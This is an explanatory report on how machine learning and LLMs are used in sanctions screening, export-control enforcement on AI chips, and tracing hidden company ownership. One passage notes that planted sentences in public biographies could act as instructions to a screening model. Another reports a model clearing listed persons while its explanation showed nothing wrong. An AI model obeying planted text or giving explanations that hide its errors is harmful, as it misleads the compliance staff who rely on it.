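# AI in sanctions enforcement, export-control evasion and economic coercion

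## What sanctions and export controls are, and where machine learning comes in

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, companies, sectors or countries, which governments impose for foreign-policy or security reasons. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. Roughly, sanctions depend on who the other party is and export controls on what the seller ships, though the two overlap a good deal. Many controlled items, such as precision machine tools or fast processors, are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Economic coercion usually means threatening or imposing economic harm to change another state's policy, and sanctions and export controls are two of its main tools.

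Banks and agencies use machine learning to find violations among very large numbers of lawful payments and shipments, and evaders use it to forge documents and run networks of companies. The processors that train and run AI models have also become some of the most contested restricted goods.

### Who makes the rules, and whom they bind

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs most US sanctions. Its best-known tool is the Specially Designated Nationals list, a public register of people, companies and ships whose assets US persons must freeze and with whom they may not deal. "US persons" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone on US soil. In practice, sanctions also affect foreign companies that pay in dollars, because the money usually goes through a US bank and the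 payment can cause that bank to break the law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on AI chips and other dual-use goods. These controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for companies in the trade by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS regulates export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer to a new user within a foreign country. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's technical classification, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence even for goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one.

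The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every member state must carry out, but they bind a bank or an exporter only once a state has written them into its own law. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since October 2006, when it held its first nuclear test. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, recounts how France, Germany and Britain began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. In the European Union, member governments agree sanctions unanimously, the resulting regulations apply directly across the Union, and national authorities enforce them. Britain has run its own regime since leaving the EU, and an office in its Treasury enforces the financial sanctions.

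Many of these rules impose strict liability, meaning that a company can break them without intending to or knowing that it has. OFAC can fine a US bank that passed on a sanctioned party's money in good faith, and BIS can fine an exporter whose goods went to the wrong place. The maximum civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's civil cases running in parallel with criminal prosecutions by the Justice Department, which need evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. The argument for strict liability is that ignorance would otherwise be the easiest defence, and that the companies in the chain are best placed to ask questions. However, a careful firm can still be penalised when a good forgery deceives it. OFAC partly addresses this by reducing fines for companies with a sound compliance programme, which is one reason firms spend so heavily on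 software.

Britain adopted strict liability for civil fines over financial sanctions in 2022. EU sanctions regulations are more lenient, protecting a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. BIS rules treat a bank that finances a forbidden export differently from the exporter. They prohibit the bank from financing the deal with knowledge of a violation, but they define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a bank that ignores obvious warnings can still be breaking the rules.

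### One shipment, from maker to end user

Suppose a US manufacturer sells forty AI servers for $12 million. The paperwork lists the end user as a data-centre company in a Southeast Asian country to which the servers can be sold without a licence. The real buyer is in China, and a sale there requires one. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a forbidden destination or user after it was sold for a permitted one, and it can happen at almost any point in the supply chain.

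The manufacturer classifies the servers, checks whether the destination requires a licence and screens its customer. Screening means comparing customers, payments or shipments with lists of restricted parties. The customer is a distributor that the manufacturer has supplied for years, so screening finds nothing. The manufacturer may never deal with the end user, and relies on a statement that the distributor passes up the supply chain.

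The distributor sells to a reseller, and should check whether the reseller is a real business, who owns it and whether it has bought such equipment before. An evader can get around these checks with a shell company, which has little or no real business and is often used to hide who is behind a deal. Finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, may mean searching registries in several countries. A new company's name also will not be on any list. In one US prosecution, the exporter was formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it shipped.

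The reseller supplies the contract with the supposed end user. That contract may be fake, or a real firm may have lent its name as a straw purchaser. Morrison Foerster advises sellers to check the story against physical facts, above all whether the buyer has the power, cooling and floor space for the machines. Forty servers with eight top-end chips each can draw around 400 kilowatts, more than a serviced office can supply.

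The freight company then books the route and often files the customs declaration. It should compare the parties, the route and the description of the goods. US court papers describe boxes with new labels and invented brand names, chips declared as "adapters", and shipping documents that name another freight forwarder as the final recipient, although forwarders usually only pass goods on.

For each payment, the bank has two names, an amount and perhaps an invoice. It screens the names, but its staff may not know what the product is. The warning signs that Morrison Foerster gives to banks include payers that match neither the buyer nor the recipient on the shipping papers, and newly formed companies that move large sums soon after a rule changes. The freight company knows the recipient and the bank knows the payer, so each can check its own information and find nothing wrong.

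Finally, BIS officers may visit the data centre to check whether the servers are there. When a visit fails, the goods have usually already gone. A successful visit does not establish who is using the servers, because a Chinese company can rent them by remote access, using chips in another country over a network without importing them. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the Commerce Department moved to close that route in November 2026.

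Little of this is specific to chips. Arnold lists intermediaries, roundabout payment routes, concealed ownership and virtual currencies as common evasion methods, drawing on a 2025 report by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. He adds that money launderers and tax avoiders use them too. This makes it harder to build a detector, because a hidden owner may indicate a sanctions offence, some other offence or none.

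### The machine-learning ideas

Machine learning is a kind of AI in which software finds patterns in past data and applies them to new data. A classifier is a program that sorts records into classes. It might take a payment's names, amount and countries, along with the ages of the companies involved, and return a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the payment resembles known violations. Someone then has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which a payment goes to a human analyst.

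A method's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of true violations it catches, and its false positives, the alerts it raises on lawful parties or shipments. Lowering the threshold for an alert increases both, and because violations are rare, false positives usually far outnumber correct alerts.

In a hypothetical example, a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are violations. Its classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful payments, or 9,999. The analysts therefore receive 10,094 alerts, fewer than one in a hundred of which are real. At twenty minutes an alert, reviewing them takes more than 3,300 hours. If the bank raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 0.05% of lawful payments, the false positives fall to about 500, which the analysts can handle. But if the detection rate also drops to 60%, 40 violations go through, and the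 bank is strictly liable for each of them.

A classifier of this sort needs records already labelled as violations or as lawful. Where these are scarce, analysts use anomaly detection, which finds records that differ from the usual pattern and needs no labelled examples of offences. This would flag a trading firm that suddenly imports servers after ten years of dealing in furniture, even if the firm had legitimately changed its business, but a smuggler who keeps to ordinary volumes would go unnoticed.

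Much of the work concerns links between records. These links can be represented as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The points may be companies, people and addresses, and the lines shareholdings, directorships or payments. Graphs are useful for applying OFAC's ownership rule, which treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even when the company is on no list. If a blocked person owns half of company A, then A is blocked, and if A owns half of company B, then B is blocked too, even though multiplying the shares would give that person only a quarter of B. If B is not on the list, a name check would miss this, so someone has to trace its ownership upwards, one company at a time.

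A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can read, compare and write it. A compliance officer can use one to check whether a contract, an invoice and a shipping document all describe the same goods, and an evader can use one to write a set of documents that agree. Arnold distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which AI helps with single steps of a scheme, from AI-enabled evasion, in which AI runs the whole scheme. He thinks AI has so far made the old methods faster and larger in scale but has not replaced them.

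### US controls on AI chips since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market, responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links that put them under the data-exchange limit.

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the data limit and adopting a measure called total processing performance. This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, against a main limit of 4,800. A second measure divides the score by the chip's area, so that makers cannot avoid the rule by selling the same technology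 in smaller chips. The 2023 rule also covered more countries, as well as companies headquartered in China that buy through offices elsewhere.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 and fell under the new limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, by Becher, describes how the US government halted H20 sales to China anyway in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed course about three months later. In January 2025 BIS had also issued a much broader scheme for chip exports, the AI Diffusion Framework. It rescinded the framework in May, saying it could hinder US innovation and complicate diplomacy.

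The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This chip has the H100's computing power with more and faster memory, so its score is more than six times the H20's. On 13 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, independent US laboratories must test the chips, sellers must screen their customers, and exports must not reduce supply to US buyers. The next day a proclamation put a 25% tariff on imports of these chips. Since they are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on the way to China, the tariff works as a tax on sales to China.

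Analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, thought the bargain was a poor one. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the licence conditions are difficult to audit once the chips are in China. In the analysts' view, the sales would help Chinese developers in the short term, and China would keep working to build its own chips anyway.

Chinese import controls held up Nvidia's H200 chips as much as US export controls did. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August under Chinese import licences. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200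 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. If $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of those chips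 as sales, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two people said.

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen two days after Kress spoke and left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said soon afterwards that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China were needed (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the halt therefore seems to come from the company or Beijing, with no sign of a new US ban behind it. That may change, as senators are to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under oath on 17 December (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks*, 2026).

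### Why the evidence is thin

Researchers can test screening software on made-up names, or search company registers, trade records and satellite images for signs of evasion. Prosecutors publish indictments, and agencies publish advisories and annual reports. Analysts estimate smuggling statistically, simulate what a new check on chips would cost, and model trade as a network to see which countries depend on which suppliers. RUSI's study of evasion relies largely on interviews and official reports, and Arnold's predictions explicitly assume that the use of AI will keep rising.

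Successful violations stay hidden, which is an obstacle for all of this work. The detection rate is the share of all violations that are detected, and outside an artificial test nobody knows the total number of violations. Court cases cover only the people who were caught, so they cannot be used to work out the total.

Agencies have good reason to keep their methods secret, since an evader who knew the alert threshold could stay just below it. US law also keeps most information in export licence applications confidential. As a result, outsiders can seldom check whether an agency's software works.

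Companies that sell screening software choose which performance figures to publish. A claim to have cut false positives by 95% is almost useless for judging the software unless the company also gives the detection rate on the same data. The invented bank above achieved that cut by raising its threshold, and it missed 35 more violations as a result.

From 2009 to 2024, a UN Panel of Experts publicly documented hundreds of cases of evasion of the sanctions on North Korea. The panel had eight members and a mandate to investigate breaches. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of that mandate, which Arnold says ended the only mechanism for monitoring the sanctions.

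## Controlled tests of name screening

Tests on made-up customers and payments can measure a detection rate because the researchers know which matches are true. Most public tests cover names and addresses.

### How software scores a name

Exact matching would miss a listed company if someone wrote "Ltd" for "Limited", so screening software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two names are. The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Turning MARTHA into MARHTA takes two substitutions, T to H and H to T. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, which seems low for a single typing error.

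Jaro-Winkler similarity, which the US Census Bureau has long used to link records of the same person, is more lenient about swapped letters. Yancey (2005), in *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage*, gives the formula. Let c be the number of characters that the two names share at nearly the same position, and t half the number of those characters that are out of order. For names of m and n characters, the basic score is

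(c/m + c/n + (c − t)/c) / 3

MARTHA and MARHTA share all six characters, but the T and H are swapped, so t is 1 and the score is (1 + 1 + 5/6)/3 = 0.944. Typing errors are rarer at the start of a name, so the method adds a bonus for shared opening letters. Each one, up to four, adds a tenth of the gap between the score and 1. These names share MAR, which adds 3 × 0.056/10 and brings the score to 0.961. Porter and Winkler's *Approximate String Comparison and its Effect on an Advanced Record Linkage System* gives the same value for this pair.

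Edit distance and Jaro-Winkler compare only letters, so they can produce both false matches and missed matches. OFAC's list includes a Havin Bank Limited. HAVIN and HAVEN differ by one letter and score 0.80 on edit distance and 0.91 on Jaro-Winkler, although a Haven Bank would probably be a different company. "Abd al-Rahman" and "Abdurrahman" are spellings of the same name, but they are four edits apart over thirteen characters and score only 0.69 on edit distance. Removing the space and hyphen first raises the score to 0.82, barely above the 0.80 for the two banks, so no threshold reliably separates pairs like these.

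OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* explains that the agency's free search service scores both the whole name and its parts, then reports the higher of the two scores. The service compares spelling with Jaro-Winkler and sound with Soundex. Users set the minimum score for results, and OFAC declines to recommend one because the facts of each search differ. *Tuning the matching algorithm*, from OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges public sanctions lists into one database, gives a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate many false positives. OpenSanctions' software first searches an index for candidates, then scores only those, and lowers the score if the birth dates or countries conflict.

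A person then has to settle each alert. In guidance amended in September 2026, OFAC tells reviewers to check which list the alert concerns and then compare the full entry, including birth date, nationality, passport number and address, with everything they know about the customer. OFAC says that many potential matches are false positives, for instance when a customer's name resembles that of a listed ship. A firm that can reasonably rule out the match may go ahead. OFAC does not confirm matches, so the firm has to decide for itself and record how it did so.

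### The Federal Reserve study

The most detailed public comparison of fuzzy matching with LLMs comes from two staff members of the Federal Reserve Board, Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025 and paired each with four other strings, one for each type of case:

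| Case type | Example for "Mellat Insurance Company" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | Mellat Insurance Company | Match |
| Positive close match | Mellat Ins. Co. | Match |
| Negative close match | Mellot Insurance Corp. | No match |
| Clear negative | Another organisation's name, chosen at random | No match |

Each model was tested on 2,756 comparisons (689 × 4). OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not one of the tested models, wrote the close matches in small batches, and Allen and Hatfield checked them.

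They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral, and Amazon's Nova. They gave each model an explanation of the task and a few examples of likely matches and non-matches, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. Removing the examples, or adding step-by-step reasoning to them, made very little difference. For comparison, they ran edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and two variants of edit distance that allow for words in a different order. They also ran a "weighted ratio", which applies several fuzzy methods to each pair and takes the best score after some adjustments.

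Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 91% fewer false positives than the four basic methods and found 40% more of the true matches. Allen and Hatfield suspected that this comparison overstated the models' advantage, since many close matches depended on routine abbreviations. When they cleaned the text first with 54 fixed replacements, such as "limited" for "ltd", the lead in detection shrank by more than half, from 40% to about 17%. The models' lead over the weighted ratio, the strongest fuzzy method, was 11%.

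The advantage on false positives held up much better. Compared with the weighted ratio on cleaned text, the larger models cut false positives by 92% and the smaller ones by 80%, while both groups improved detection by 11%. Because that improvement is relative and no method can find more than 100% of the matches, the weighted ratio must have found about 90% of them or fewer.

The choice of threshold also mattered less for the models. Fuzzy methods gave similar scores to positive and negative close matches, so raising the threshold removed false alerts but lost many true matches. The models' scores clustered below 10 for non-matches and above 90 for matches, so moving the threshold from 80 to 95 changed little.

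The models were far slower than the fuzzy methods, though. The larger models averaged 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about 0.007 seconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one payment against a list of 10,000 names one at a time would take 75 minutes.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to the model

Allen and Hatfield use a model cascade, in which methods that need little compute settle the easy cases and an LLM handles the rest. If the two strings are identical, the program returns 100. Otherwise it calculates their weighted ratio. It returns 0 if the ratio is below 45 and 100 if it is above 98, and sends anything in between to the LLM.

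With the larger models, the cascade cut the average time for 400 comparisons by 45%, from 180 seconds to 99. With the smaller models, it cut the time by 39%. Using only Mistral Large, the fastest of the larger models, brought the time down to 49 seconds. Accuracy was almost identical with and without the cascade, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, was around 99% for each.

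Allen and Hatfield set the two limits using the same kind of data they then tested the cascade on. They compared the weighted ratio with the correct answers and placed the limits where errors began to rise. A bank would have to find its own limits from past alerts, and names from other languages might need a much lower floor. Otherwise the cascade would discard a badly transliterated name before it reached a model.

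The 45% saving probably also depends on the mix of cases. Half of the study's full set consisted of identical or randomly paired strings, which the steps before the model can mostly settle. When a bank compares a payment with an entire list, nearly every pair is an obvious non-match, so the cascade would settle a much larger share without the model. The number of pairs left for the model could still be large, and Allen and Hatfield did not measure it.

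### How far the Federal Reserve result carries

GPT-4o generated the close matches, so the names may vary in ways that other language models find unusually easy to sort out. Many of the examples use abbreviations like "Int'l" and "Ltd", and the harder problems in real data, such as names cut off by a payment system or entered in the wrong field, may look quite different. The test also did not include names that evaders had deliberately altered to get past the software.

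The strings came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Allen and Hatfield sensibly picked countries whose language and alphabet they could check themselves, to control quality. But they point out that the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. They left out personal names because the lists contain so many phonetic transliterations of them.

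The study also compared strings in pairs, so it measures the last step of screening and does not show how many listed parties an earlier search would have missed. Like any name check, it does not cover ownership tracing.

True matches made up half of the study's pairs, but they are extremely rare at a bank. Suppose the illustrative bank described earlier, which wrongly flags 1% of its million payments, had only ten true hits among them. Cutting its roughly 10,000 false alerts by 92% would leave about 800 and reduce reviewing time from over 3,300 hours to about 270. Even if all ten true hits raised alerts, only about one alert in 80 would be real, so a person would still have to review them carefully. If the fuzzy method was already finding nine of the ten, an 11% gain in detection would mean one more hit.

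It is far from certain that a bank would get the full 92%. The study's false positives came mostly from invented near-misses such as Mellot for Mellat, whereas many of a bank's false alerts concern people with exactly the same name as somebody on the list. Comparing names cannot clear those alerts.

### Personal names, other scripts and whole lists

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name and a country. OpenSanctions' older rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98, close to the maximum, although their national identity numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people.

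The pair is one of 755,540 in a public dataset that Smith and colleagues assembled from OpenSanctions' records, which draw on 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. Each record can include dates, identity numbers and aliases as well as a name. A search index had already removed the easy non-matches, so those that remain resemble the alerts that reach an analyst.

On samples of these pairs, the rule-based matcher scored 91.3% on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of claimed matches that are correct. GPT-4o scored 99.0%, and a DeepSeek model small enough for a bank to run on its own machines scored 98.2%. These scores are a little inflated because about 77% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would score 87%. A third of the pairs are also links that OpenSanctions' software merged automatically after an analyst had matched the people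 or companies behind them, so they are all matches by construction.

False positives fell from 14.1% of all pairs with the rules to 0.9% with GPT-4o, a cut of 94%, which is close to the Federal Reserve figure. Detection did not improve, as the rules missed 0.6% of true matches and GPT-4o missed 0.9%. OpenSanctions had set its matcher to catch nearly everything and let analysts deal with the false alerts, which left almost no room to improve detection. The 11% gain in the Federal Reserve study may therefore be due as much to its thresholds of 80 and above as to the models.

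Smith and colleagues' results give only weak support for expecting newer models to do better than those in the Federal Reserve study, which date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro did about as well as the older GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.5, given the standard prompt, rejected false matches very reliably but missed 8% of the true ones. The LLMs' mistakes were concentrated in cases where names were written in different scripts or where the models treated a small discrepancy, such as a birth date one day out, as proof of a different person.

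*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) tested models, outside the sanctions setting, on 601 pairs of names belonging to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. The pairs were given in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected over 98% of the pairs that belonged to different people, so a bank that checked only false positives would not notice how many matches the model missed.

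Much of the failure came from the model's threshold for answering "yes". It usually scored same-person pairs higher than different-person pairs, but nearly all the scores fell on the "no" side. Adding a constant, chosen on separate data, to every score raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair) from 52.5% to 87.9%. A bank could make the same correction if it had enough labelled pairs in each script. This would not fix every error, because the model also ranked pairs somewhat less well in Devanagari. Gopal and colleagues tested fairly small models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, and today's leading models may do much better.

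The closest test to a bank's full procedure is *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, November 2026). Huyut built 12,200 synthetic customers and screened them against 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU lists. Of the customers, 1,200 were listed people under various spellings and the rest were innocent. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, included Turkish spellings of Arabic and Cyrillic names and registered the hypotheses before running the models.

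The largest losses of true matches came before any LLM was involved. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 90.5% of those with names rendered from Cyrillic and 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Adding embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that software can find similar ones, raised the figure for Turkish spellings to 74%. If all ten true hits in the illustrative bank above had been Arabic names in Turkish spelling, fuzzy matching would have missed about three of them, and a better model at the next step could not have recovered them.

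Three open models then did the first analyst's job, following a written policy to clear alerts or escalate them to a senior investigator. Of 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered alerts, a simple rule based on birth dates escalated 298. Google's Gemma 4 escalated 7, a Qwen model 86 and a DeepSeek model 206. The models' advantage came from clearing customers who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different, similar-looking surname, which the rule could not do.

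They also cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed persons. Huyut had decided beforehand that a model would count as safe if its miss rate was demonstrably less than two percentage points worse than the rule's, and all three passed. But the rule had also missed some listed persons, which should have been impossible. A check found that a fault in the data generator had given 21 listed persons birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule had been right to clear them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed the safety test.

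The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek's model treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, although the policy said to tolerate them. Gemma 4 mostly failed by treating reordered or mistyped names as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, the Qwen model described the name and date as compatible but still cleared the customer, so a reviewer who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong.

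Huyut concludes that ordinary code should compare the dates and a model should judge only the names, though the study did not test that arrangement. Huyut also argues that human checks should concentrate on the alerts a model clears, because the model could wrongly clear a listed person. These checks will matter more from July 2027, when EU law will require meaningful human intervention in automated decisions to accept or refuse a customer. The customers in the test were synthetic. The models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning mode off, so stronger systems may miss fewer listed people.

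### Matching on context

When a name and birth date don't settle an alert, an analyst will often read about the person. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (May 2026) describes an attempt to automate this when merging records of sanctioned people and politicians from different lists. Conventional matching first proposes a pair of records. One LLM then decides whether they describe the same person, and a second, told to act as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If the two disagree, the pair goes to a human. The prompts also contain advice for each kind of list, such as that IRA splinter groups must stay separate.

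In one case, two records of a Chinese politician had the same name in Chinese characters, the same birth month and the same ethnicity. The first model proposed merging them. The reviewing model flagged that one record listed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in Gansu's, and the case went to a person. In another case, two Austrian records of substitute councillors had a similarity score of 0.97, but one was for a councillor in the village of Schlins and the other for one in Schruns. OpenSanctions says a matcher limited to structured fields would have caught neither problem.

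Models have also wrongly rejected a match because one record listed a person as defence minister and the other as prime minister, although one person can hold both posts at different times. OpenSanctions gives no error rates, so its examples show that the method can work but not how often. It was also merging lists of fairly prominent people, about whom plenty has been written, whereas a bank often has only a name and an address for the other party to a payment.

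Using more text also brings risks. A bank's internal notes on customers may be private and prejudiced, and OpenSanctions doubts whether they are fit to use as evidence. Public biographies can be manipulated. Public relations firms edit Wikipedia pages, and a politician could plant a sentence in an official biography that a model would read as an instruction. OpenSanctions therefore prefers parliamentary and government pages, and it links each claim to its source so that someone can check the decision later.

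## Finding shell companies and hidden owners in registries and payment records

Even a perfect name matcher would clear a trading firm that isn't on a sanctions list but belongs to someone who is, because nothing on the invoice resembles an entry on the list. To catch such a firm, someone has to find out who owns it, and who owns its owners.

### OFAC's 50 Percent Rule

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as blocked once blocked persons together own at least half of it, and the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Suppose P and Q are on OFAC's list, and companies X and Z are not. P owns 50% of X, X owns 25% of Z, and Q owns another 25% of Z. X is blocked because P owns half of it, so Z is also blocked because X and Q together own half of Z.

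Suppose P and Q are blocked persons. P owns 50% of company X, X owns 25% of company Z, and Q owns another 25% of Z. Under OFAC's rule, Z is blocked. X is blocked because P owns half of it, so X's full 25% stake in Z counts, and Q's 25% brings the total to 50%. Multiplying the shares along the chain would miss this, because it counts only 12.5% for P and gives a total of 37.5%.

Software can apply the rule by going through the companies repeatedly. On each pass, it adds up the stakes that blocked holders have in each company and marks the company as blocked if they total at least 50%. It stops when a pass marks nothing new. In the example, the first pass marks X but finds only Q's 25% in Z. The next pass also counts X's stake and marks Z.

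Small errors matter most near the 50% threshold. If P owned 49% of X, X would not be blocked and its stake in Z would not count, leaving Z's total at 25%. Multiplying the stakes instead would only lower the total from 37.5% to 37.25%. One out-of-date shareholding can therefore give the wrong result for a company and every company below it.

Since 2014, OFAC has added up the stakes of different blocked persons, even when they have no connection with each other. Britain's test requires a stake of more than 50%, or control, and its Treasury office does not normally combine the stakes of unconnected people. A bank in London might therefore lawfully deal with a company in which two unconnected blocked persons hold stakes, while a bank in New York had to freeze the company's money.

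OFAC's 50 Percent Rule measures ownership, so a company is not automatically blocked if a listed person runs it but owns only 30% of it. That limit is less firm than it was. The law firm Davis Polk describes enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a US trust that OFAC treated as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even without owning half. OFAC has since issued guidance on sham transactions, which Davis Polk finds hard to reconcile with the 50 Percent Rule. A program that calculates ownership correctly could therefore still clear a company that OFAC considers blocked.

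### The BIS affiliates rule

For years, a company's listing on BIS's Entity List did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries, though BIS advised exporters to treat the connection as a warning sign. A listed company could therefore buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and it could quickly set up a new one.

BIS closed that gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes it as modelled on OFAC's rule. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), it extended export restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by parties on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, or under certain sanctions programmes. BIS added together the stakes of several listed owners. It also counted stakes held by unlisted companies that were themselves restricted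 because of their owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so a calculation like the one for Z applied to exports. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not determine the size of its stake generally needed a licence.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. Thompson Hine notes that the suspension applied to all countries. Just before the year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also suspended its own controls on 16 US companies and organisations for another two months. The matching periods suggest that the two governments are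 holding both measures as bargaining chips.

As of early December 2026, exporters do not have to apply the 50% test to the Entity List, but they may have to from January. Tracing customers' owners is slow, so a firm that waits until January to start will have little time.

### From registry files to a scored graph

The first step is entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same company or person. A registry may list "Kestrel Trading Limited" with a company number, while a customs record has "KESTREL TRDG LTD" and a postcode. Software finds likely pairs much as it does in name screening, then merges the records whose other details agree. A shared registration number is usually enough to match two company records, but people seldom have an identifier that appears in every source.

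A wrong merge does more damage here than in name screening. If the software merges a listed Ivan Petrov with an innocent one, it assigns the innocent man's companies to the listed man, and the 50% calculation then marks their subsidiaries too. In *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, a study of leaked offshore records, Bingham (2026) judged about a quarter of the name matches to be spurious. When more than ten people shared a name, the software found a "match" almost every time.

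One safeguard is to treat a shared name as a clue and keep the records separate. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a system that searches the Swiss commercial registry using a graph with nodes for companies, people, events and names. Two directors with the same name can link to the same name node without being merged into one person.

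The next step is to link the merged records in a graph, with a date and a percentage on each shareholding where the source gives them. The ownership links are used in the 50% calculation. Other links, such as a shared address or registering agent, do not prove ownership, but they can suggest that companies that look independent are connected.

Analysts then score red flags, such as an address or director shared with hundreds of other companies, incorporation a few weeks before a large order, or a business that does not fit its purchases. US prosecutors describe front companies with several of these features in chip-smuggling cases. *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry* (2021), a Dutch study that looked for unlicensed firms selling directors and addresses, describes a woman who directed 11 companies, mostly as the only director, at an address used by 100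 companies. The owners were often missing from the data. People labelling the cases by hand had to check whether the companies formed one corporate group, which would be an innocent explanation, and whether the director held a licence.

Single shell-company flags are very common. The data company Moody's counted 19 million companies worldwide that raised one of its seven flags in November 2023. More than 900,000 raised two or more, 34,000 raised three, and only 162 raised four. An agency could investigate 162 companies, but a careful evader would probably not be among them.

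A short life is another warning sign of a shell company. Asian Trader's *UK shell companies posing as convenience stores* reports that SmartSearch, which sells anti-money-laundering software, found 3,097 dissolved British shops and salons that had lasted about six months on average. SmartSearch says up to £464 million moved through them. These companies are suspicious as a group, but new shops often fail, so a short life is weak evidence against any one of them.

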